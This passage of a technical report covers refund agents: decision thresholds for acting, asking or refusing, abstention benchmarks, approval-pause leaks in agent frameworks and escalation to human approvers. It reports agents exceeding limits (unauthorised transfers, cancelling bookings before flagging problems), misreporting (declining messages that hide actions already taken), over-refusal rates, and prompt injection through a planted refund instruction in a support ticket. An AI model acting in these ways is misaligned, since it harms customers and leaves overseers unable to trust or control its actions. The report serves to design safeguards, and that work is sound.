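The company can give different amounts of detail to different recipients. Its own record should contain the exact rule and the facts behind the decision. The message to the agent should state which requirement the agent can still meet, or that it should stop trying. The customer needs to know that no money has moved, whether the decision is final, what she can do next, and whether any earlier step has already changed her order. If the order is registered to someone else, the company can tell her that it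 doesn't match her account, without naming the other customer. She can then object if the registration is wrong.

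## Deciding whether to act, ask or refuse

The agent has no judgement to make when a mandatory condition, such as the manager's approval, is unmet, but it does in two other cases. In the first, the rules leave the decision open, for example when a customer requests 450 euros, which is below the 500-euro limit, for goods that she says arrived broken. In the second, a rule applies but it is uncertain whether its condition holds, perhaps because the identity service found only a near match for her name. In the second case, the agent can ask or refuse, but it can't pay until the check finds a proper record.

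The right choice depends on how likely a mistake is and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Engineers worked out the basic rule for this choice in their work on machines that read printed characters.

### From reading machines to learning to defer

A reading machine can name a character or reject it, which usually means that a person has to read it. Chow (1957) gave weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected cost. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), described the best rejection rule. Suppose an error costs 1, a rejection costs $t$ and a correct reading costs nothing. If the most likely reading has probability $q$, naming it costs $1-q$ on average, so the machine should reject the character when

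$$1 - q > t$$

If a rejection costs a twentieth as much as an error, the machine rejects every character it is less than 95% sure of.

Chow also related the share of characters rejected, $R(t)$, to the share misread, $E(t)$:

$$E(t) = -\int_0^t s \, dR(s)$$

Raising the threshold slightly lets through characters whose chance of being misread is almost exactly $t$. The error rate therefore rises by $t$ times the fall in the rejection rate. If the machine's probabilities are right, an operator can work out the error rate from the rejection rates without anyone finding the errors.

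Selective prediction handles the same trade-off without assigning a penalty to rejection. The company might decide that at most 1% of the refunds the agent handles alone may be wrong, and then try to have the agent handle as many as possible within that limit. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, object that researchers developed this approach for single answers. An agent in the middle of a task also has to consider uncertainty from earlier steps and what it can no longer undo.

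Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every rejection, however good the person who takes over. In learning to defer, the penalty depends on that person's decisions. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), Madras and colleagues introduced this problem in *Predict Responsibly* (2017). In this literature, "defer" means passing the case to a person, so it corresponds to what this report calls escalation, not deferral.

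Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier $h$, which predicts, together with a rejector $r$, which decides who handles the case. With $y$ for the right answer and $m$ for the expert's decision, the combined loss has this form:

$$L(h,r) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)=0] + \ell_{\text{exp}}(m,y)\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)=1]\big]$$

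If all errors are equally bad, the best rejector hands a case to the expert exactly when the expert is more likely than the classifier to be right. A hard case stays with the classifier if the expert would do even worse on it. The yes-or-no choice makes the loss difficult to minimise directly, so Mozannar and Sontag train on a smoother substitute and prove that, with enough data, it leads to the same optimum. The method needs only samples of the expert's past decisions.

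### A refund with three options

Return to the customer with the broken goods. Suppose a wrong refund costs the company 800 euros in all, counting the 450 euros and the work of tracing and correcting the payment. Wrongly refusing her costs 40 euros in complaints and lost business. Asking a reviewer costs 6 euros, and the reviewer misses one wrong refund in ten but never blocks a right one. Let $p$ be the chance that the refund is wrong. The expected costs are

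$$\text{act: } 800p \qquad \text{ask: } 6 + 80p \qquad \text{refuse: } 40(1-p)$$

The 80 in the middle is a tenth of 800, for the wrong refunds that the reviewer misses.

| Chance that the refund is wrong | Act | Ask | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | **4.00** | 6.40 | 39.80 |
| 5% | 40.00 | **10.00** | 38.00 |
| 20% | 160.00 | **22.00** | 32.00 |
| 50% | 400.00 | 46.00 | **20.00** |

Paying and asking cost the same when $800p = 6 + 80p$, which gives $p = 6/720$, or about 0.8%. Asking and refusing cost the same when $6 + 80p = 40 - 40p$, which gives $p = 34/120$, or about 28%. The agent should pay when $p$ is below 0.8%, ask when it is between 0.8% and 28%, and refuse when it is higher. Without a reviewer, the agent would switch from paying to refusing at 4.8%.

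If the refund is 800 euros and the manager's approval is missing, the agent can't pay on its own and should ask at every $p$ up to the upper limit. With the same costs and $p$ at 0.1%, asking costs 6.08 euros on average, while paying would have cost 0.80. The company accepts the extra expense because it doesn't want large payments to depend on an agent's estimate of $p$. Similarly, in Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's framework, a requirement of the operation itself triggers a pause, regardless of the model's general confidence.

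The limits are only as reliable as the cost estimates used to set them. The 40 euros include the company's loss from a wrong refusal but not the customer's loss of the 450 euros she was owed. If the company set the cost of a wrong refusal at 400 euros, the agent would keep asking until $p$ reached 82%.

### A worse reviewer or a wrong estimate

Let the reviewer miss a share $m$ of wrong refunds. The agent should then pay below $6/(800(1-m))$ and refuse above $34/(40+800m)$.

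| Wrong refunds the reviewer misses | Pay below | Refuse above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75% | 85% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.8% | 28% |
| 3 in 10 | 1.1% | 12% |
| 5 in 10 | 1.5% | 7.7% |

The upper limit moves much more than the lower one because wrong refunds are common near it, which makes the reviewer's misses expensive. A reviewer who misses more than about 84% of wrong refunds is never worth asking. If the original reviewer also blocked one correct refund in ten, the limits would be 1.4% and 26%.

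A wrong $p$ can do more damage than a mediocre reviewer. Suppose the agent estimates the chance of a wrong refund at 0.5% when it is really 5%. It then pays the refund, at an average cost of 40 euros, when asking would have cost 10. If its estimates are always half the true value, the company has to halve its limits, to about 0.4% and 14%. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes of data. The company could set different limits for broken and lost parcels if the agent misjudges one more than the other.

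Checking an estimate near the lower limit takes a lot of data. If the agent estimates a 0.8% chance of error for each of a thousand refunds and eight turn out to be wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.6%. The company also shouldn't expect a more capable model alone to make the estimates reliable. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which evaluates 15 agents on 12 measures, including calibration, reports that recent gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability.

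### AgentAbstain and its paired tasks

Most agents go ahead, ask or decline without calculating a $p$ and comparing it with a limit, so researchers can only measure how often the agents chose correctly. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments, such as file stores and banking systems. Each pair has one task the agent should carry out and a second version in which the researchers changed one thing in the request, the environment or the tools, so that the agent should decline or ask.

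One task is to confirm that a policy document is the approved 2024 version and then write a briefing from it. In the half of the pair where the agent should stop, the file's data gives the year as 2024 but the official registry gives 2025. An agent passes that half only if it withholds the briefing and explains that something is wrong. For the 131 pairs that involve changing something, a program checks whether the agent made a forbidden change, and the language model GPT-5.4 judges the agent's final message. The other 132 pairs ask only for information, so the result depends only on the message.

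The main score counts a pair only if the agent gets both halves right. An agent that always refuses scores zero because it fails the half of each pair where it should act. An agent that always acts also scores zero. If an agent ignores the task and acts at random with probability $a$, it passes a pair with probability $a(1-a)$, which is never more than 25%, so an agent has to tell the two halves apart to score higher.

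The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, effectively tied with Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. Thirteen models scored below 50%, and the average was 45.7%. On average, models passed 80.6% of the acting halves but only 59.1% of the stopping halves. Only Opus 4.7 did better at stopping (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%).

The results by trigger are averages over the 17 models:

| Trigger | What it could look like for a refund | Pairs right, average | Pairs right, best model |
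|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient tools | The agent has no tool for checking identity | 67% | 97% |
| Tool failure | The identity service returns an error | 56% | 76% |
| Emergent risk | The order record turns out to carry a fraud warning | 55% | 74% |
| Missing parameter | The customer gives no order number | 51% | 69% |
| Ambiguous action | "Sort out my last order" could mean a refund or a replacement | 39% | 53% |
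| High stakes | The request is for an implausibly large sum | 36% | 53% |
| Conflicting constraints | The customer wants to cancel the order and also receive it | 33% | 69% |
| Conflicting evidence | The courier and the warehouse disagree about the damage | 28% | 40% |

Agents cope much better with a missing or broken tool than with two facts that contradict each other. This matters for refunds because conflicting evidence doesn't block a payment, as a missing tool often does. Performance didn't differ significantly between triggers present at the start and those that surfaced during the work. Models also weren't noticeably more careful when a mistake would change something, passing 58.5% of the stopping halves in those tasks and 61.8% in the information tasks.

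A low score can come from poor judgement or from a badly placed threshold, and Liu and colleagues separate the two with signal detection theory. Let $H$ be the share of stopping tasks on which the agent declined, and $F$ the share of acting tasks on which it declined. With $z$ as the inverse of the normal distribution function,

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

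$d'$ measures how well the agent tells the cases apart, and $c$ measures how much it leans towards acting. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 have almost the same $d'$ (1.78 and 1.73), but GPT-5.5 leans towards acting ($c = 0.47$) while Opus 4.7 hardly leans either way ($c = 0.01$). They are like two agents in the refund example that are about equally good at spotting wrong refunds but use different limits.

Models can score higher than 59.5% with a different setup. Opus 4.7 reached 64.1% in another harness, and Gemini 3 Flash went from 40.1% to 62.9% with a stricter system prompt, although the researchers wrote that prompt knowing the eight triggers. Each model ran each task once, which leaves a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way. Language models generated the tasks, though human reviewers rated 94% to 98% of a sample as well designed. There is no human baseline. The newest models tested were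 GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results don't cover later ones such as Claude Opus 5.5.

### Acting first and declining afterwards

In one task, the user asks the agent to cancel a flight and rebook under conditions that contradict each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, leaving the user with no booking. The contradiction was in the original request, so they could have caught it before acting.

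Across all the stopping halves, agents declined properly in 59.9% of runs. In 17.8% they took no forbidden action but did not say that anything was wrong. In 19.7% they went ahead without any sign of doubt. The remaining 2.6%, or 115 runs, ended with a message declining the task, but in 98 of these the agent had already taken the forbidden action. Someone who read only the message would not know about the action. GPT-5.1 failed this way in about one in ten of the tasks that involved changes.

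Few of the failures were due to missing information. In the tasks where the trigger surfaced during the work, 74% of the failures came after the trigger appeared in a tool's output. In one case, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a required verification tool was missing and then made unauthorised transfers of $500. In another, three models tried to send $5 million from a personal account, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

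### Deciding what to ask for

An agent that stops still has to choose a useful question. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian sort the reasons for stopping into three gaps, and each gap has its own remedy:

- A *specification gap* means that the operation lacks information it requires. If a user writes "give Sarah a bonus", the agent should ask which Sarah, how much and why.
- A *verification gap* means that the agent can't confirm something it depends on, such as whether an earlier payment went through. It should make one limited check and hand the case to a person if that doesn't settle it.
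- An *authority gap* means that nobody has approved this particular high-impact step. The agent should describe exactly what it is about to do and ask for approval.

Which steps count as high-impact is for the company to decide, because a model can misjudge that or be talked out of it.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute agents' tendency to go ahead regardless to how people train and score them. Many benchmarks give credit only for finished tasks, so a guess that might be right scores at least as well as a question. They cite an earlier finding that graders for web agents give zero both to an agent that declines and to one that leaks the user's credit card details. In the refund example, that would mean giving a question the same score as a wrong payment.

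Their own test had 120 scenarios with a gap and 24 in which the user had supplied what was missing, all in personnel work or server administration. The agents were tested with no policy, with a policy in the system prompt, and with checkpoints that tested each tool call before it ran. A separate model, GPT-4o, judged whether the user had authorised the step. Each cell gives the share of the 120 hazardous actions that were blocked, then how many of the 24 authorised actions were carried out.

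| Model | No policy | Policy in the prompt | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51%, 22 of 24 | 63%, 20 of 24 | 88%, 18 of 24 |
| GPT-4o | 53%, 19 of 24 | 83%, 1 of 24 | 90%, 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68%, 17 of 24 | 78%, 19 of 24 | 90%, 20 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62%, 7 of 24 | 76%, 2 of 24 | 90%, 19 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80%, 11 of 24 | 82%, 15 of 24 | 91%, 22 of 24 |

GPT-4o carried out only one authorised action with the policy in its prompt, because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. The checkpoints did better on both counts for most models, but they can't explain the whole gain, because a component that only blocks calls can't raise the number of authorised actions Opus 4.6 carries out from 7 to 19. The three setups also had different system prompts, which presumably account for part of the gain. The missing tenth of hazardous actions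 isn't necessarily harmful, since the researchers suggest that in those scenarios the agent declined by itself and never reached a checkpoint. With only 24 authorised scenarios, each action changes the result by about four percentage points.

### Judging a source useless and carrying on

An agent can reach the right judgement and still not act on it. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, October 2026) gave agents questions to answer with a search tool that the researchers could make fail. Each agent had eight actions. When the tool returned only unrelated paragraphs, the agents whose judgements the researchers recorded called the results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five such judgements in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching to answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on one of 284 questions, although it got 114 right when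 the researchers forced it to answer at that point.

An agent that stops late might be running out of actions, so the study compares agents at the same step. Its measure $\Delta$ is the probability of answering when the agent has judged every result so far useless, minus the probability when the latest result was useless but an earlier one was useful. An agent whose decision to answer depends only on the step number scores zero. The four open models scored between -0.11 and -0.02 without intervention.

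Adding information to the prompt changed when the agents stopped but mostly not why. When the researchers stated the budget, the smaller models answered on their last action. When the budget was doubled, the models searched for twice as long and did no better. When the prompt included the stopping rule, only two of the four open models followed it, and only partly. The researchers then had the harness enforce the rule, so that after five useless results in a row the agent could only answer. This raised success with a failing tool for every model tested. Counting the words each result shared with the question detected useless results about as well as the agents' own judgements.

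Claude Sonnet 5, the newest model in the study, was the only one whose decisions to stop partly followed the evidence without help. It still used up its budget on 45% of the questions where the harness rule would have stepped in. When a tool was failing, the rule raised the model's success rate from 40% to 51% in a sample of 100 questions.

In this study, "stopping" meant answering from memory, which would be the wrong way to settle a refund. The failures were also artificial, and the researchers chose a limit of five for tools that recover after at most three failures. Even so, the study gives the company reason not to rely on the agent to act on its own doubts. If the courier's system keeps returning nothing useful about the broken parcel, the harness can count the failed lookups and send the case to a reviewer.

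### The cost of refusing too much

Every measure that makes an agent stop more often also stops some work that should go ahead. Researchers first documented this problem, called over-refusal, in chatbots. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe two benchmarks for it, OR-Bench and XSTest, which collect harmless requests that models tend to refuse, often because they resemble dangerous ones. A test made up of harmless requests can't measure how often a model goes ahead when it shouldn't. A developer who tests for only one of these errors can therefore improve the score by making the model more or less likely to refuse.

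Liu and colleagues added a cautious instruction to the system prompt and tested models on pairs of cases, one where the model should stop and one where it should act. With the strict version, Gemini 3 Flash, which had leaned heavily towards acting, passed 75% of the stopping cases, up from 44%. Its unnecessary refusals and questions rose only from 5.4% to 11.5% of the acting cases. For Opus 4.7, which was already cautious, unnecessary refusals and questions rose from 18.8% to 40.7%, and its score on pairs fell from 59.1% to 51.2%. A company therefore has to test such an instruction on the model it uses. *AbstentionBench*, which covers unanswerable questions, found that a careful system prompt helps but doesn't fix models' difficulty reasoning about uncertainty. It also found that training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average.

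Stopping is the right response in half of AgentAbstain's tasks, but most refund requests are probably legitimate. Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 are wrong and the models stop at the same rates as in the benchmark. With its normal prompt, Opus 4.7 would stop about 8 of the 10 wrong requests and 186 of the 990 legitimate ones. Gemini 3 Flash would stop about 4 wrong requests and 53 legitimate ones. If every stop is a question to the reviewer in the earlier example, Opus 4.7 costs about 3,500 euros and Gemini 3 Flash about 5,200. If every stop is a refusal, Opus 4.7 costs about 9,100 euros and Gemini 3 Flash about 6,600. Opus 4.7, the more cautious model, is therefore cheaper only if it asks instead of refusing, but AgentAbstain gives the same credit for both.

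There is also a limit to how many questions the agent can ask, because the 6-euro figure holds only if the reviewer has time to look properly. Wrong refusals are harder to notice than wrong refunds. A wrong refund eventually turns up in the accounts, but a customer whom the agent wrongly refused may just shop elsewhere. To find out what the agent's refusals cost, the company has to pick some at random and have a person decide those cases again.

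## Whether a pause, rejection or cancellation actually stops the action

Even if the agent or the check correctly decides that a refund must wait for a manager, the money can still go out if the software doesn't carry out that decision. Most companies get this software from a framework, a library that supplies most of the agent's harness, often including an approval pause, a cancel function and a time limit. *Stop Means Stop*, a July 2026 preprint by an independent researcher, tested such controls in six widely used open-source frameworks. In each one, at least one action went ahead after it should have been stopped.

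### What an operator expects

A manager who relies on these controls expects four things:

- Nothing happens during the pause.
- A rejected action never happens.
- Resuming the work does not repeat an action that already happened.
- Nothing takes effect after someone cancels the work or its time limit runs out.

Frameworks rarely guarantee all this explicitly, but descriptions of them encourage readers to believe it. LangChain, which makes the LangGraph framework, describes its approval function as a way to "pause graph execution" (the graph is the whole workflow). A guide on DZone, a website for programmers, describes this kind of pause as "Nothing happens until a decision is made."

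### How an email gets out during the pause

Suppose a customer's 800-euro refund needs approval, and the agent also has to send her a confirmation email. The model requests both at once. In LangGraph, this can happen:

1. The framework starts two parallel branches in the same step, one for the refund and one for the email.
2. The refund branch reaches the approval request and stops.
3. The email branch contains no approval request, so it continues and tells the customer that 800 euros are on the way.
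4. The step ends. Only now does the framework return control to the company's program, which shows the manager the request.
5. The manager rejects the refund, but the customer already has the email.

In this case, the pause held the refund. If a developer had put the approval request in a branch parallel to the refund instead of before it, the money would have gone out despite the pause. A faster reply from the manager wouldn't help, because the parallel action finishes before anyone can answer. In one test, a real web request from the parallel branch arrived 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection.

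The researcher also generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval request. All 577 actions scheduled for the same step as the pause still ran. None of the 363 actions that depended on the approval ran, nor did any of the 331 actions in parallel branches that were scheduled for a later step. If the email branch had first needed a separate step to look up the customer's language, the pause would have delayed the email. A developer could remove that step to save time without realising that it affects approvals.

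The leak appeared in all five frameworks that request approval before an action runs. These five represent four independent designs, because two of them are the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph. The sixth framework, CrewAI, requests human feedback only after the tool has run.

The company can fix this case by making the email branch wait for the refund's result, which is the right order for a confirmation anyway. Setting this order in advance is harder when the model decides during the conversation which actions to request together.

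### How often models trigger the leak

To measure the leak, the researcher ran four live models 300 times each across three tasks. A run counted as a leak if the model requested a consequential action together with a harmless lookup and the action took effect during the pause. This happened in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and none with DeepSeek's model.

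The test workflow always put the approval request in one branch and the consequential action in the other, so every combined request led to a leak. The figure of 215 therefore measures how often models combine requests. If the approval had come directly before the action in the same branch, only the lookup would have run during the pause. The three tasks also tend to produce combined requests. Across a wider set of ten tasks, GPT-4o combined them in 14% of runs and Sonnet 4.6 in 4%.

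For the refund company, it matters more how often a model requests two changes at once, such as a payment and an email. On τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, models mostly made changes one at a time. GPT-4o requested two or more changes together in 9 of the 52 turns when it made changes, and the Claude model never did. But when the researcher chose tasks with two independent changes, such as publishing software and notifying the team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. A refund with a separate email resembles those tasks. Newer models may behave differently, and nobody has measured how often models request changes together in real companies.

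An attacker can make combined requests more common. When a support ticket contained a planted instruction to issue a refund, GPT-4o requested the refund together with lookups in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, and Sonnet 4.6 in 7. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in none. In the same kind of workflow, all 121 of these refunds went out during the pause.

### Repeated and late actions

The other failures varied more between frameworks:

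| Framework | Parallel action runs during the pause | Resuming repeats an action | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| LangGraph (JavaScript) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | yes | no | yes | no |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | yes | no | yes | yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | yes | no | yes | no |
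| CrewAI | no approval beforehand | not tested | yes | timeout reported only after the action |

LangGraph repeats actions because it resumes by rerunning the whole node, the unit of the workflow that paused for approval, rather than continuing from the line where it stopped. Suppose a node pays the customer a 50-euro goodwill credit and then pauses until a manager approves the remaining 750 euros. When the manager approves, the node starts again and pays the credit a second time. The frameworks that avoided this stored the results of completed work.

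LangChain documents this behaviour. It advises developers to put actions after the approval request or in a separate node, or to make them idempotent, so that doing them twice has the same result as doing them once. In the forum thread *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a developer complains that this advice would force them to split nodes in two just to make their code run once. According to one reply, the rerun is intentional.

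Cancellation, by contrast, fails when the framework can't interrupt code that is already running. In Python, a framework can usually cancel a task that regularly hands back control, but not a function already running on a separate thread. The framework reports the cancellation, but the function continues and the refund arrives later. In JavaScript, the frameworks can't interrupt even tasks that regularly hand back control. In another LangGraph forum thread, *How can I implement the ability to interrupt and resume execution*, a person replying warned that the framework saves its progress only between steps, and knew of no official way to force a running workflow to stop.

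A late payment after a timeout is especially risky because programs often retry after a timeout. If the first payment is still on its way, the customer gets both, for a total of 1,600 euros. OpenAI's framework avoids one version of this problem by rejecting time limits on tools it can't stop, which seems better than accepting limits it can't enforce.

Sturdier workflow software solves only part of the problem. The researcher ran the same tests on Temporal, an engine that records each completed step so that a workflow can survive a crash. It didn't repeat actions on resuming, but a parallel action still ran during the pause, and actions could still take effect after a cancellation or timeout. This is consistent with Temporal's documentation, which describes cancellation as something the task has to cooperate with. A task that regularly reported back to the engine did stop when cancelled.

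### Bug or intended behaviour

The researcher found 13 public reports of related failures in the frameworks' issue trackers. Five were about parallel approvals, six were about repeated work, and two were about cancellation. None described an action taking effect while someone was still deciding, so the evidence for that failure comes from the researcher's own experiments. However, in the thread *Getting Multiple Interrupts at the same time from graph*, a LangGraph user expected the first pause to stop everything, but a second branch kept running. Someone replied that this was probably how it should be.

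That is reasonable for a framework designed to run work in parallel, because a pause in one branch shouldn't stop another from looking up a delivery address. But a manager who reads "pause" may assume it also stops emails and payments.

According to LangChain's *LangGraph v0.4*, the release lets a person answer several pending requests at once. LangGraph's developers also closed three bugs in January 2026 that concerned how answers reach parallel requests. These changes help each answer reach the right branch, but they don't stop an action in a branch that made no request. A request to the developers for a general solution was still open when the preprint appeared. LangChain's current documentation covers version 1.2.12, while the version tested was 1.2.7. It still describes the rerun on resuming and gives no warning about actions in parallel branches.

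The preprint gives a short argument for why the leak is hard to remove. If several branches run at once and a pause stops only its own branch, then either the other branches hold their actions until the decision, some of those actions go ahead, or a component outside the step's own schedule decides when each action may run. A framework could hold the actions, but it would lose much of the speed of running changes in parallel. The researcher chose to use an outside component.

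### How SoundGate works

SoundGate is a small program that runs separately from the framework. A developer wraps each tool that has effects in about 20 lines of code, which ask SoundGate for permission before the tool acts. Each request names the run (the piece of work it belongs to) and a key for the action, such as "refund for order 4417", and states whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then works through a fixed list:

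1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If it has already released this action in this run, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected this action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The framework's branches still run in parallel, and LangGraph still reruns its nodes. But the first test blocks a thread left over from a cancelled run, and the second blocks a rerun from paying the goodwill credit again.

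In the email example, SoundGate holds only the actions the company has marked as needing approval, so an unmarked email would go out while the refund waited. If the company marks both, the manager has to decide on each, because rejecting the refund doesn't reject the email. Cancelling the whole run drops both. SoundGate therefore makes each marked action wait for its own decision, but it doesn't guarantee that nothing happens during a pause.

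If the key identifies only the order, SoundGate treats a legitimate second refund for another item in that order as a duplicate and refuses it. If the software creates a new key for every attempt, SoundGate can't recognise a repeat.

### What the tests and proofs cover

With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs leaked. This was expected, because the researcher marked the consequential action as needing approval and then rejected it. The more informative result is that SoundGate also blocked every failure found in the six frameworks without changes to their source code.

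The researcher proved the main safety rules for a mathematical model of SoundGate's core, including that it never releases the same action twice. The proof holds for any number of runs and actions, but it covers the model, not the running code. The code matched the model in 12 million randomly generated operations, which is strong evidence but not proof that they always agree. This work exposed two bugs that ordinary testing had missed, one of which allowed a held action to be released twice.

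SoundGate adds little delay. In 20 τ-bench conversations with automatic approval, it released all 20 changes that the agent requested and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each. When it saved each decision to disk first, so that a crash couldn't erase it, the median delay in load tests was about 7 to 11 milliseconds. A company is likely to spend far more effort finding every tool that needs a wrapper than writing the wrappers.

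All of this depends on complete mediation, meaning that every action must pass through the check, so a tool that a developer forgets to wrap runs unchecked. If the operating system lets tools connect only to SoundGate, a forgotten tool fails visibly on first use. Tools that act through shared files or other local channels need separate restrictions. A tool that can reach only SoundGate can't reach the bank, so the company would need another component, such as He and Yu's broker, to make the approved payment.

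SoundGate can't recall an action after releasing it. If the manager cancels while an approved refund is on its way to the bank, the customer still gets the money. Some payments take two requests, one to reserve the money and another to transfer it, and each needs its own permission. If the manager approves the reservation but rejects the transfer, the money stays reserved until someone releases it.

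## Escalation to people

If the check holds the 800-euro refund until a manager decides, somebody has to choose the manager, show her what she needs to know, wait for her answer, and record it in a form the check can use. Companies mostly build this step themselves, but two proposals from 2026 would standardise it. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) describes a shared workspace in which people and agents exchange tasks, reviews and decisions. The protocol is a draft with two working reference programs. *A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent could find and contact a person. Liang, Cui and colleagues demonstrated it in one simulated case and did not measure whether it led to better decisions.

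### Who may approve

The request should go to someone the company has authorised to approve this kind of refund at this amount. A2H gives each person a Human Card, a directory entry that agents can search, with the person's role, expertise, contact details and current availability. In the paper's example, an agent repairing an online checkout service searches for someone who is available and knows Kubernetes. It finds Bob, a senior engineer, and later asks him to approve a restart of the live system. Bob's card also has the tag "approver", but the agent didn't search for that tag, so it could have found a knowledgeable colleague with no authority to approve anything.

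For a mandatory condition, the check therefore has to verify the responder's authority when the answer arrives. In CHAP, every message goes through a program called the coordinator, which checks the sender's role and authority before it accepts a decision. The company still has to write the rules that the coordinator applies.

One of those rules should be that whoever requests the refund can't approve it. If the agent has misread the ticket, or planted text has misled it, its own approval would only repeat the mistake. A second agent that the first one starts and instructs is no better, because the first agent can pass on the false claim or tell it to approve. The employee who gave the agent the task shouldn't be able to approve the refund either. Saltzer and Schroeder made a similar case in 1975 for mechanisms that need two keys held by different people, so that no single accident or deception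 opens the lock.

The agent also shouldn't choose among the eligible managers, since it could learn which of them approves most readily. The manager's login has to be out of its reach, because an agent that can read her email can follow an approval link sent to her. Twilio's *Introducing A2H* describes an unrelated protocol with the same name, in which the person approves with a passkey, a login credential tied to her device, and the software returns a signed response. An agent with access only to her mailbox couldn't produce that signature.

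### What the approver needs to see

*ESCALATE.md* (2026), a proposal for a standard approval file, sensibly recommends that the request state the action in plain English, the agent's reason for it, its cost, whether it can be reversed, the alternatives considered and the deadline. For the refund, the manager also needs the receiving account, earlier payments for the same order, and the rule that requires her approval.

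In A2H, the agent writes the summary and the details. If a false claim in the ticket has misled the agent, the summary will probably repeat it, and the manager will judge the case on that claim. The check should instead take the amount, account and order history from the company's records and show the agent's explanation separately, labelled as the agent's.

An A2H permission request allows only yes or no, while CHAP offers five responses: approve, reject, override (approve a changed version), abstain, and escalate to someone else. Abstaining lets a manager who knows the customer personally step aside without appearing to refuse the refund or ignore the request. If she overrides, CHAP records what she changed and why, and the changed action must pass the check again. In the paper's example, a reviewer changes the amount of a customer credit, which takes it over a second threshold, so another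 reviewer must also decide. When several reviewers are involved, CHAP can require one approval, a minimum number, or everyone's, and it can give some people a veto.

### When nobody answers

An A2H permission request blocks the agent until the person replies, but the paper sets no deadline and doesn't cover requests that nobody answers. CHAP has short questions, called whispers, with a deadline and a default. A default is fine for some questions, such as whether to read an unclear clause cautiously, but for a mandatory condition the only acceptable default is not to act.

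The refund requires a manager's approval, and her silence isn't approval. She may be ill, asleep or busy. Silence is also most common when there are too many requests, so if it counted as approval, an agent or an attacker could get refunds through by sending more requests than she can read.

The company could pass an unanswered request to a deputy with the same authority after two hours, and let it lapse at the end of the next working day. The deadline should be shorter if the facts behind the request change quickly. The company should record the request as lapsed rather than refused, because a refusal would imply that somebody had considered it. The action must stay blocked throughout the wait, which the approval pauses in several agent frameworks didn't guarantee.

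Some existing designs stop when nobody is available to respond. *ESCALATE.md* stops the agent completely by default if nobody responds by the deadline, with automatic denial as an alternative. Claude Code's auto mode hands over to the user after its reviewing model has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. If Claude Code is running without a way to ask the user, it ends the process.

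### Limiting the answer to this refund

When Bob approves the restart in the A2H example, the agent receives the request's number, Bob's identity and his decision. The response omits the action, so the surrounding software has to link the number to one exact action and prevent the agent from changing it afterwards. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards process, includes the action in the record by having a verified person sign it. For a refund, the check can then compare the signed version with the requested one and mark the approval as used when it pays.

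In most of the errors Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had identified the danger but inferred too much from a real sign of consent. For example, a user had written "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the model treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

CHAP keeps decisions in a log that participants can add to but not rewrite. The coordinator changes the state of a task and writes the log entry in one step, so an approval can't take effect without leaving a record. But Shahid and colleagues state that the protocol offers no defence against a person who approves without reading, and how carefully people read depends partly on how many requests they get.

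### A reviewer with twelve requests an hour

Suppose a reviewer takes five minutes per request on average and can therefore handle $\mu = 12$ an hour. If $\lambda$ requests arrive per hour, at random and independently of each other, the average time from request to decision is

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

This is the standard result for one person who takes requests in order and needs a randomly varying time for each.

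| Requests per hour | Reviewer's time in use | Average time to a decision | Undecided after an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 67% | 15 minutes | 2% |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes | 14% |
| 11.5 | 96% | 2 hours | 61% |
| 12 | 100% | grows without limit | approaches 100% |

Going from 10 to 11.5 requests an hour adds 15% to the work but makes the wait four times as long. Requests sometimes arrive in bunches, and the reviewer can clear a bunch only in time she would otherwise have free. At 12 requests an hour, she has no free time. The last column also shows that if requests were approved automatically after an hour without a response, then at 11.5 requests an hour most refunds would go out before anyone had decided on them.

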